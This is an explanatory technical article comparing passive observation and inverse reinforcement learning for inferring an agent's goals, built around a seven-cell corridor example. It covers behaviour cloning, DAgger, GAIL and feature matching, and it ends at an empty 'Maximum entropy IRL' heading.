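# Inferring an agent's goals: passive observation and inverse reinforcement learning compared

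## The task: from observed behaviour to a goal

Goal inference means observing some of an agent's behaviour and working out a goal that would explain it. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, and the observer may be a person or a program. Psychologists study people's ability to do this under the name theory of mind. Economists estimate preferences from choices. Since about 2000, computer scientists have developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that take behaviour as input and return a numerical description of the agent's goal.

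An observer can infer an agent's goal by passive observation, using a fixed record of the agent's behaviour, or by IRL, which usually also requires trying things out in the agent's environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists potentially unlimited trial runs among the common assumptions of IRL. This assumption is the reason for the complaint that standard methods need privileged information. Comparing the two approaches requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward.

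### States, actions and values

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, and an action, a, is something the agent can do in it. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

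The reward function, r(s, a), attaches a number to each action in each state. The standard assumption is that the agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less later rewards count, and at γ = 1 the agent does not discount at all. States, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a more general scheme, in which the agent receives only partial observations and builds an internal state from them. The usual simplification is to assume that the agent observes the state itself.

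The last definition is the action value, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows some given policy from then on. If it acts as well as possible from then on, the values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ open to the agent there. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q.

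In a simple example, a corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with an apple in cell 0 and a pear in cell 6. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, the agent does not discount future rewards, and the run ends when it reaches the object it wants. If the agent wants the apple, stepping left from cell 3 has value −3, because the apple is three steps away. Stepping right has value −5, because the agent then needs four more steps to get back to the apple. If the agent wants the pear, the two values are swapped.

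### Goals and reward functions

In everyday speech, a goal is a state or object to reach, like the apple. Classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, treats a goal similarly, as a yes-or-no test on states. Such a goal is easy to turn into a reward function. In *Subjective functions* (2025), the agent receives a reward of 1 when it has reached the goal state and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, every extra step cuts the value of arriving by a tenth, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. The corridor's penalty for each step serves the same purpose. The numbers differ, but under both reward functions the agent heads straight for the apple.

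A reward function can also express things that a single goal cannot, such as that the apple is worth a detour of two steps but not of four. But its numbers have meaning only through the preferences they produce between ways of acting, as Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, using a reward of "7" as an example.

There are also preferences that no reward function of the form r(s, a) can produce. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward function can produce. For example, suppose an agent passes through two doors in turn, opening each with its left or right hand, and cares only about using the same hand both times. To rank left-left above left-right, the reward function must give the left hand more reward at the second door, but to rank right-right above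 right-left, it must give the right hand more reward there. It can't do both unless the state at the second door includes which hand the agent used at the first.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines when rewards are enough to express a goal. According to Abel and Ho's account of the paper, a preference must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and one further axiom about rewards over time. An observer who uses a method that returns a reward function therefore assumes something about the agent before looking at any data.

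### Linking wants to actions

The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how the agent acts given what it wants. The simplest model assumes that the agent always acts optimally, but this is brittle. An optimal agent seeking the apple would never step right, so a single stray step to the right would permanently rule out the apple as its goal.

Most work therefore uses a softer rule. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In the version that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give, Q is the optimal action value:

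P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions a′ available in s, and β is the rationality parameter. Take the apple-seeker in cell 3 with β = 1. Then exp(−3) is about 0.0498 and exp(−5) about 0.0067, so the agent steps left with probability 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067), or 0.88. At β = 0 it would step left or right with equal probability. At β = 2 it would step left 98% of the time, and as β grows further its choices approach optimality. Only the product of β and Q enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and a value such as β = 1 means little until the reward for each step is fixed.

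According to *Human irrationality* (2021), the Boltzmann model is the most popular model of noisy choice in reward inference. The best argument for it starts with a chooser who settles for a good enough reward on average and does not insist on the best. Many sets of choice probabilities would achieve that average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that the Boltzmann form has the greatest entropy of these, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that people or animals choose this way.

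Variants of the formula are common, and not all of them give 0.88.

- Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, include a Bayesian baseline in which the probability of a step falls exponentially with the distance that would remain to the goal. In the corridor the remaining distances are 2 and 4, and the answer is again 0.88.
- If the apple-seeker discounts at γ = 0.9, the two values become −2.71 and −4.10, and the probability of stepping left drops to 0.80.
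- Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a "soft" Q, which replaces the best continuation with a smoothed maximum over all later options. With no discounting, the same noise level, and left as the only move from cell 6, this gives 0.84.

Rawat and Rust also point out that the two fields they survey read the noise differently. In the economists' models the agent always picks what is best for it, but has passing tastes that the observer cannot see. The IRL literature builds in a direct preference for randomised choice. (Their notation is a trap for the unwary, too: β in their article is the discount factor.)

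### What the observer has access to

Methods differ most in what they require the observer to have. The table runs from most to least.

| Access | What the observer has | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | The rule itself | "Left lowers the cell number by 1, right raises it by 1" |
| Simulator that can start in any state | A sample of the next state for any state and action it names | Put a dummy in cell 5, step it right, see where it lands |
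| Rollouts only | Trajectories from policies of its own choosing, from the usual start | Send a dummy off from cell 3 |
| Fixed dataset with varied behaviour | Recorded steps from several ways of behaving, and no way to get more | Old logs of walkers going both ways |
| Demonstrations only | The agent's own states and actions | 3, left; 2, left; 1, left |
| States without actions | The agent's states | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
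| Raw video | Images, from which it must work out even the states | A film of the corridor |

In the top three rows, an observer with more access can always reproduce what an observer with less would see. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, orders the ways of interacting with an environment by this principle. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a simulator that accepts any state and action, called a generative model, removes the need to explore. Such a simulator is hard to provide. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out that to start a robot arm in an arbitrary state, the observer has to know which positions and velocities are physically possible. Its compromise is a simulator that returns only to states it has already visited, which requires only saving checkpoints. Most reinforcement learning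 algorithms need only rollouts.

These differences can determine whether a learning problem is tractable. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) study a learner that sees rewards and looks for a nearly optimal policy within a given class. They prove that neither being able to return to visited states nor having a well-spread set of starting states is enough to make the problem tractable in general. Having both is enough in environments where a few hidden states generate everything the learner sees.

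Lower in the table, the order is less strict. A good fixed dataset may cover states that the observer's own rollouts would rarely reach, so it can be more useful than its position suggests. Moving from varied data to demonstrations does lose information, however, because a record of one consistent agent doesn't show where other actions lead. For example, an observer who sees the agent take three steps left along a corridor can't tell whether the corridor continues to the right. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) argues that IRL from such data alone is close to behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to choose the action the agent chose in each state.

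In the corridor, no information is lost if the actions go unrecorded, since a move from 3 to 2 can only be a step left. Missing actions matter more for a robot. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person guiding a robot's arm by hand, where the states are joint angles, the actions are torques, and recording both can be difficult or impossible. One advantage of state-only records is that the demonstrator and the learner don't need to share the same dynamics, so a slow robot can learn from a fast one. Video adds the problem of viewpoint, and turning it into robot actions generally requires some footage with the actions labelled. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) presents a system that doesn't need labels and instead gathers its own experience through rollouts in an interactive environment.

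A passive observer can still know the dynamics. For example, someone who watches a stranger in a corridor already knows how walking works. The observer cannot run rollouts, question the agent or see its reward, but can use prior knowledge.

Questioning the agent and seeing its reward are separate privileges, and an observer at any level of the table can have either. Questioning includes asking the agent to perform again under conditions the observer chooses. In Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer first cycles through the available dynamics, then picks those in which another demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. As a result, it needs significantly fewer demonstrations. Seeing the reward is normal in reinforcement learning, but in IRL the reward is the unknown, and an observer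 who could see it would have little left to infer.

### Predicting, copying, and saying what the agent wants

An observer may want to predict what an agent will do, copy its behaviour, or identify what it wants. People often confuse these aims, partly because one answer can serve all three when the environment doesn't change. Suppose ten recorded runs all go straight from cell 3 to cell 0. The observer would predict that the agent will go left again, copy it with a policy that steps left in cells 3, 2 and 1, and say that it wants the apple.

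If the apple and the pear are swapped, the copy still walks left and arrives at the pear. The hypothesis that the agent wants the apple at least gives a prediction for the new layout, namely that the agent will turn right. That prediction may be wrong, because ten identical runs fit a preference for the left end of the corridor equally well.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) follows the convention that imitation learning recovers the policy and IRL recovers the reward function, but notes that researchers disagree on the terms. In practice the two overlap, because many people infer a reward only to imitate better. For example, a robot may have to act under different dynamics from those of the demonstrations, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) presents IRL as a way to handle this by finding the reward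 and then planning afresh. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward function that produces the right behaviour does no harm if the purpose is imitation, but is a failure if the purpose is to learn someone's preferences.

Economists similarly distinguish summarising behaviour from recovering the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied so little over the years that a summary of past purchases could not show what a large cut would do. A model of what car buyers want could still be used to predict the effects. It predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

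A model can predict behaviour well without explicitly representing what the agent wants. Doering and colleagues simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations in six categories and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. They trained one network to predict the destination through explicit estimates of the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. A matched network had the same training signals but did not have to predict through those estimates. The first network was competitive with the second but not clearly better. Its advantage was that the researchers could overwrite the inferred preference, which shifted the predicted destination towards places of the new type. They could train it only because the simulator supplied each pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs, which no real record of behaviour contains.

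An observer who knows what an agent wants may still predict its behaviour poorly, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume the observer knows the agent's decisions, their outcomes and the utility the agent is maximising. In their example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments and then meets patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease are consistent with everything the observer has seen, but they would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments for these patients. In other cases the observer can rule out some actions, and this tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the original data.

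## What reinforcement learning and imitation learning need

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning both return a policy, not a goal. They still matter to an observer who wants to infer a goal, because IRL methods use them as components and copying an agent's policy is the simplest way to predict what it will do next. The table shows what the observer must supply for each method.

| Method | Record of behaviour | Reward | Rollouts | Answers from the agent |
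|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | At every step | Yes | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | States, actions, next states | Logged in the record | No | No |
| Behaviour cloning | States and actions | No | No | No |
| DAgger | States and actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | States and actions | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial imitation from states | States | No | Yes | No |

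### Learning from reward

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step the learner corrects one of these estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose a learner has to find the apple in the corridor, every estimate starts at 0, and α is 1/2. Stepping left from cell 1 ends the run with a reward of −1, so Q(1, left) moves to −0.5. A second such step moves it to −0.75, and with repetition it approaches the true value, −1.

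Without r the learner can't compute the correction. It also needs many trials. As Rawat and Rust explain, the estimates are sure to converge only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including actions that look bad. A common solution is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then. Reinforcement learning works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. It is much harder to use for teaching a robot to scramble an egg, because nobody knows what reward function to write down.

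In offline reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't try actions itself. It gets a fixed dataset of steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and applies much the same correction to them. It can misjudge actions that the dataset lacks. Suppose the corridor log contains only steps to the left. Q(2, right) then keeps its starting value of 0, because no step in the log corrects it. The maximum in the formula picks this 0 over the negative value of stepping left, so Q(3, left) settles at −1 when it should be −3. Q(3, right) is also still 0, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate steps right from cell 3, away from the apple.

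*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this extrapolation error. One of the main remedies is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour in the data. The book also recommends trying behaviour cloning first. If an offline reinforcement learning algorithm can't beat it, the dataset may contain too little information to improve on the recorded behaviour, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates. Someone who has only watched a stranger can't use offline reinforcement learning, because the record doesn't include the stranger's rewards.

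### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning needs only pairs of states and actions. It picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, by minimising the average of

−log π(a | s)

over all the pairs in the record. Ten runs from cell 3 to the apple give 30 pairs, all of them steps to the left. A policy that steps left with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one that always steps left has a loss of 0. Cells 4 and 5 never appear in the record, so the loss is the same whatever the policy does there.

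Cloning needs neither a reward nor interaction with the environment. *SynIL* (2026) says that recent foundation models for robots are trained in almost the same way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that IRL usually assumes interaction for its last step, in which the learner trains on the inferred reward. Because cloning needs so little, Sun and van der Schaar list it as a possible method in four of the seven problem settings they compare, including IRL from a fixed record.

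The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors compound. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step of a 100-step run. If it recovered at once from each error, it would take one wrong step per run on average. But an error can take it to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it hasn't learned what to do. If its first error leaves it lost for the rest of the run, it takes 37 wrong steps on average.

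Longer runs make this worse in two ways, because there are more chances to go wrong and more steps left to suffer from it. With an error rate of 0.1%, a clone that never recovers loses about 5 steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classical bound:

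J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, T is the number of steps (the horizon), ε is the error rate in states the demonstrator visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of T²ε = 100, which is the most a run can cost, so it guarantees nothing. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon.

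Ross and colleagues also saw the problem when they cloned a human player's steering in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. More laps of data did not help, because a good driver's laps are nearly alike and don't show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the clone didn't learn what to do right next to one and often got stuck there.

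### When longer runs do no harm

The classical bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead start from the number of recorded runs and bound the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. For a deterministic demonstrator, this chance is the same whether the clone or the demonstrator is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The demonstrator's own runs are therefore enough to estimate it. With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone trained with the loss above satisfies

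J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is now expected total reward, R is the largest total reward possible in a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the run does not appear. For example, with 1,000 runs, 1,000 candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the clone falls short by at most 0.085, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

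This result has several conditions:

- The demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates.
- The total reward must not grow with the length of the run. If every step can earn up to 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length.
- The clone must use the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step. With a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with the length too, and if every step can earn a reward, the quadratic growth returns.
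- The demonstrator must be deterministic. For one that randomises, such as a Boltzmann-rational agent, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, and longer runs did not make the clones noticeably worse. Clones did get worse at closing brackets in the right order as sequences grew longer, because longer sequences required a more complex policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that length also increases error when the demonstrator's policy is not among the candidates, because the misfit of the best candidate is multiplied by a factor that grows with the horizon.

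### Continuous actions and noisy demonstrators

A clone can match a choice between left and right exactly, but it can only approximate a torque or a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own.

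The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy is safe in its own world but unstable in the other, and the recorded runs don't show which world the learner is in. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the recorded runs well will fail badly in one of the worlds. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning and IRL without rollouts, so switching to either doesn't help. It would help to know the dynamics or to have demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

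Practitioners have found partial remedies, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why two of them work. In action chunking, the clone chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again. This prevents exponential growth in error if the system is stable on its own. For other systems, someone can add noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the record shows how the demonstrator recovers. In one simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the demonstrator. But adding noise requires control of the recording, so an observer with an old record can't do it.

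Noise in the demonstrator's own choices is a different problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who follows a good policy but takes a corrupted action some fraction of the time. To match the good policy from recorded runs alone, a learner may need a number of runs that grows exponentially with their length. If 5% of actions are corrupted and a run has 100 steps, only 0.6% of runs are free of corruption. If each slip leads somewhere new, only those few runs show what the demonstrator meant to do near the end. This matters to an observer who wants to know what the agent was trying to do, but one who only wants to predict the agent, slips included, can clone the noisy behaviour as it is.

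Current offline methods often use a second dataset alongside the demonstrations. *DexDICE* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the learner tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. Because demonstrations are scarce, the learner uses additional recordings to learn where actions lead. These recordings may contain poor behaviour and don't need reward labels.

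### Asking the demonstrator

If the observer can run the clone and question the demonstrator, it can collect the data that the original record lacks. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed for this:

1. Train a clone on the recorded runs.
2. Run the clone and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those states.
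4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

If the corridor clone strays into cell 4, the apple-seeker answers "left", and the next clone learns to go back. The extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in states the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator then takes over. In the corridor, u is 2, for the step in the wrong direction and the step back. The loss then grows in proportion to T, but if mistakes are hard to undo, u may grow with T as well, and the advantage disappears. After 15 rounds of one lap each in the racing game, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track.

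The benefit of querying the demonstrator depends on whether we count runs or labeled states. Under the conditions listed above, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that queries the demonstrator can improve on cloning in general with the same number of runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each state the demonstrator labels, and proves that querying can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. The advantage is much larger with a noisy demonstrator, where Sriraman and colleagues show that the data needed with querying grows only polynomially with the horizon. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

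Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which the demonstrator never visits the most informative state. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks what the demonstrator would do can identify the demonstrator's policy very quickly, but neither cloning nor DAgger does this. Similar queries can also help when inferring goals. An observer who can swap the apple and the pear and ask the agent where it would go now may learn more from one answer than from ten more identical runs.

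### Comparing rollouts with demonstrations

Rollouts are useful even if the demonstrator answers no questions. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), the learner runs its current policy and trains a classifier to distinguish its own state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. It then updates the policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards pairs that the classifier wrongly classifies as the demonstrator's. The learner alternates between these two steps until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two sets of pairs.

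Suppose the learner sometimes steps right from cell 3 and then has to come back from cell 4. The demonstrations contain no steps from cell 4, so the classifier can recognise those steps as the learner's. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, so it discourages the step into cell 4. The learner can correct its course without being told what the demonstrator would have done there.

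Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two older methods on nine simulated control tasks, using short demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL's main drawback is that it needed about as many rollouts as it took to train the demonstrator from the true reward.

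GAIL gives the learner a reward at every step, but this reward depends on the learner's current policy and doesn't necessarily reflect what the demonstrator wants. Once the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's, an ideal classifier gives every state-action pair a probability of one half, so no action is rewarded more than any other. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that GAIL can't be fully classified as IRL. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also notes that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to the true reward. Some later adversarial methods are designed to return a usable reward.

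### Imitation from states alone

Cloning is impossible if the record contains no actions, because there is nothing for the policy to predict. Adversarial imitation can still work, since the classifier can compare states. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) trains it on single states, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) on transitions from one state to the next. Transitions carry more information. For example, an agent that keeps walking clockwise around a ring of cells visits every cell as often as one that walks anticlockwise, so a classifier needs transitions to tell them apart.

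The learner still has to find out which actions produce those transitions. Suppose it moves along the corridor by pressing one of two unmarked buttons. Watching the demonstrator go from cell 3 to cell 2, however many times, won't tell it which button to press, but it can find out by pressing one. In general, a learner needs examples of states, actions and next states together to work out the missing actions. These can come from rollouts, from another dataset with the actions recorded, or from prior knowledge of the dynamics. An observer who only wants to know the goal may not need the actions.

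### The case for cloning

Cloning has an advantage over every method that infers a goal because it assumes nothing about the demonstrator's rationality. Foster and colleagues' guarantee applies even to demonstrators that are far from optimal. Suppose an agent wants the apple but is afraid of something near cell 1, and turns back there half the time. An observer that assumes perfect optimality can't explain this behaviour as wanting either the apple or the pear. A clone learns to turn back in cell 1 half the time.

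A clone is also easy to check. The observer can set aside some of the runs, train on the rest, and compare the predicted actions with the real ones. This only tests prediction under the recorded conditions. A low error on single actions doesn't guarantee that the clone will succeed when it runs by itself. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that its success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it will encounter.

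Cloning does make other assumptions. The recorded state has to include whatever the agent was responding to, and it may not if a human demonstrator can see or feel things that the robot's sensors miss. The record should also come from one agent, or at least show which agent is acting. If half the runs come from an apple-seeker and half from a pear-seeker, a clone given only the cell number will step left from cell 3 half the time, which neither agent does.

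### Why a copied policy is not a goal

If the state consists only of the cell number, a clone still predicts "left" after someone swaps the apple and the pear, because its input is unchanged. If the state also includes the positions of the fruit, "go left" and "go to the apple" both have zero loss on the recorded runs, so training could produce either.

Runs recorded after a swap would distinguish the two. A clone trained on both layouts could then predict the agent's actions correctly in each, but the observer would still have only action probabilities and would have to infer from them that the agent wants the apple.

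A clone can be converted directly into a reward function, but that reward can still fail when the dynamics change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, under the soft version of Boltzmann rationality, setting r(s, a) = log π(a | s) always reproduces the observed policy. For an agent that steps left from cell 3 with probability 0.88, this gives a reward of −0.13 for stepping left and −2.13 for stepping right. This reward can be used to compare policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. If someone reverses the controls so that the action "left" moves the agent to the right, the reward is still higher for "left", and an agent that maximises it will head for the pear.

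## Inverse reinforcement learning when the environment can be sampled

The reward log π(a | s) restates the agent's policy without explaining it. IRL looks for a reward function that would give the agent a reason to act as it does. To test a candidate, the observer must know where the agent's actions lead, or be able to find out. Russell (1998) set out the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. The observer must find the reward function that the agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of what the agent senses if those matter, and a model of the environment if one is available. Control theorists had been working on a version of this problem, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s.

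### Ng and Russell's condition

The first IRL algorithms came from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their simplest case there are finitely many states, each with its own reward R(s). The observer knows the agent's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. Relabel the actions so that action 1 is always the one the agent takes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their main theorem. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

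(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

and the inequality has to hold in every state. The symbols stand for the following:

- R is the list of rewards, one for each state. It is the only unknown.
- P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent does what it normally does. To fill it in, the observer needs the agent's action in every state, including states that never appear in the record.
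- Pₐ is the same table for an action the agent doesn't take. The observer needs one for every such action.
- γ is the agent's discount factor, and I is the identity matrix.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state, which is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Multiplying this by P₁ gives the average value of the next state if the agent follows its policy, and multiplying by Pₐ gives the average if it takes action a instead. The policy is therefore optimal when no other action leads to a higher average value.

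Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent in the corridor always steps left until it reaches cell 0, where it stays. If the reward is 1 per step in cell 0 and 0 elsewhere, the values of cells 0 to 3 are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, and they keep falling to the right. Stepping left always leads to a higher-value cell than stepping right, so this reward satisfies the condition. A reward of 1 in cell 6 alone does not, because an agent maximizing it would step right from cell 5.

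A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, since both sides are then zero. Every policy is optimal under that reward, including the one the agent follows. A reward of 5 in every cell satisfies the condition for the same reason. Any reward that never rises from left to right also satisfies it.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding two preferences. Among the rewards that satisfy the condition, they chose one that makes the agent's action much better than the next best, with a limit on the size of the rewards. They also penalised large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. The condition and both preferences are linear in R, so a linear programming solver can find the answer quickly. But the preferences don't come from the agent's behaviour, so an observer who applies them gets a simple reward function even if the agent's goals aren't simple.

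### The feasible set

Instead of choosing one reward, an observer can keep all of them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the feasible set as every reward function r for which

J(agent; r) = J*(r)

J(agent; r) is the expected total reward of the agent's policy under r, and J*(r) is the highest expected total reward of any policy. If the observer assumes only that the agent is optimal, behaviour in one environment can narrow the reward down only to the feasible set. Every reward in this set fits the behaviour perfectly, and a longer record of the same policy can't separate them. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, Russell recognised in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward.

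The feasible set depends on the dynamics, so an observer who doesn't know them has to sample the environment. With a simulator that can start in any state, the number of samples needed grows at most with the square of the number of states, which is manageable for a corridor. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently in large state spaces without further assumptions, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear combinations of known features.

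They propose grading rewards by the gap J*(r) − J(agent; r). One stray step to the right from cell 3 excludes the apple as a goal under the strict definition, but under the graded one it only gives the apple a gap of 2, the return lost to the detour. The observer decides how large a gap to tolerate.

The graded version is also much easier to compute. The observer explores the environment, then checks whether any particular reward fits the behaviour well enough. With linear dynamics, the exploration needed grows as

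H⁵ d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where H is the length of a run, d the number of features, ε the accuracy and δ the permitted chance of failure. The number of states doesn't appear. An observer with a shortlist of possible goals is therefore in a far better position than one who wants every goal that could explain the behaviour.

### Feature matching

Most environments have too many states for each to have a separate reward. A common solution is to build the reward from features, which are measurements of the state, such as a car's speed:

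R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Only the k weights are then unknown. If μ(π) is the list of discounted feature totals that policy π can expect over a run, the value of the policy is w·μ(π), each total multiplied by its weight and the results added up. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to imitate a demonstrator without having to find its true weights. Their procedure has four steps:

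1. Add up the features in the demonstrator's recorded runs.
2. Take some policy and find its feature totals. *(This uses the environment.)*
3. Find the weights, within a fixed limit on their size, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if the margin is close to zero.
4. Find the best policy for those weights, and go back to step 2 with it. *(This uses the environment.)*

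Suppose the corridor has two features, "ended at the apple" and "ended at the pear", and the demonstrator ends at the apple in 9 of 10 runs. With no discounting, its average feature totals are (0.9, 0.1). A policy that wanders at random from cell 3 has totals of (0.5, 0.5). The weights that most favour the demonstrator over this random policy are positive for the apple and equally negative for the pear. The best policy under these weights always goes to the apple, so its totals are (1, 0).

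In the next round, the demonstrator has to score higher than both policies. It scores higher than the wanderer only if the apple has the higher weight, and higher than the apple-seeker only if the pear does. The largest possible margin is therefore zero, which occurs when the weights are equal, and the procedure stops. A learner that follows the apple-seeker in 80% of runs and the wanderer in the other 20% averages totals of (0.9, 0.1), which exactly match the demonstrator's, but the final weights show no preference between the fruits.

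Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner's performance comes close to the demonstrator's, measured by the demonstrator's own reward, but they acknowledge that the procedure may never recover that reward. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the number of rounds grows only roughly as k log k, but each round includes a full planning problem. Feature matching suits an observer who wants a competent copy of the demonstrator, but it can fail to identify the goal even in the corridor example.

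### Maximum entropy IRL

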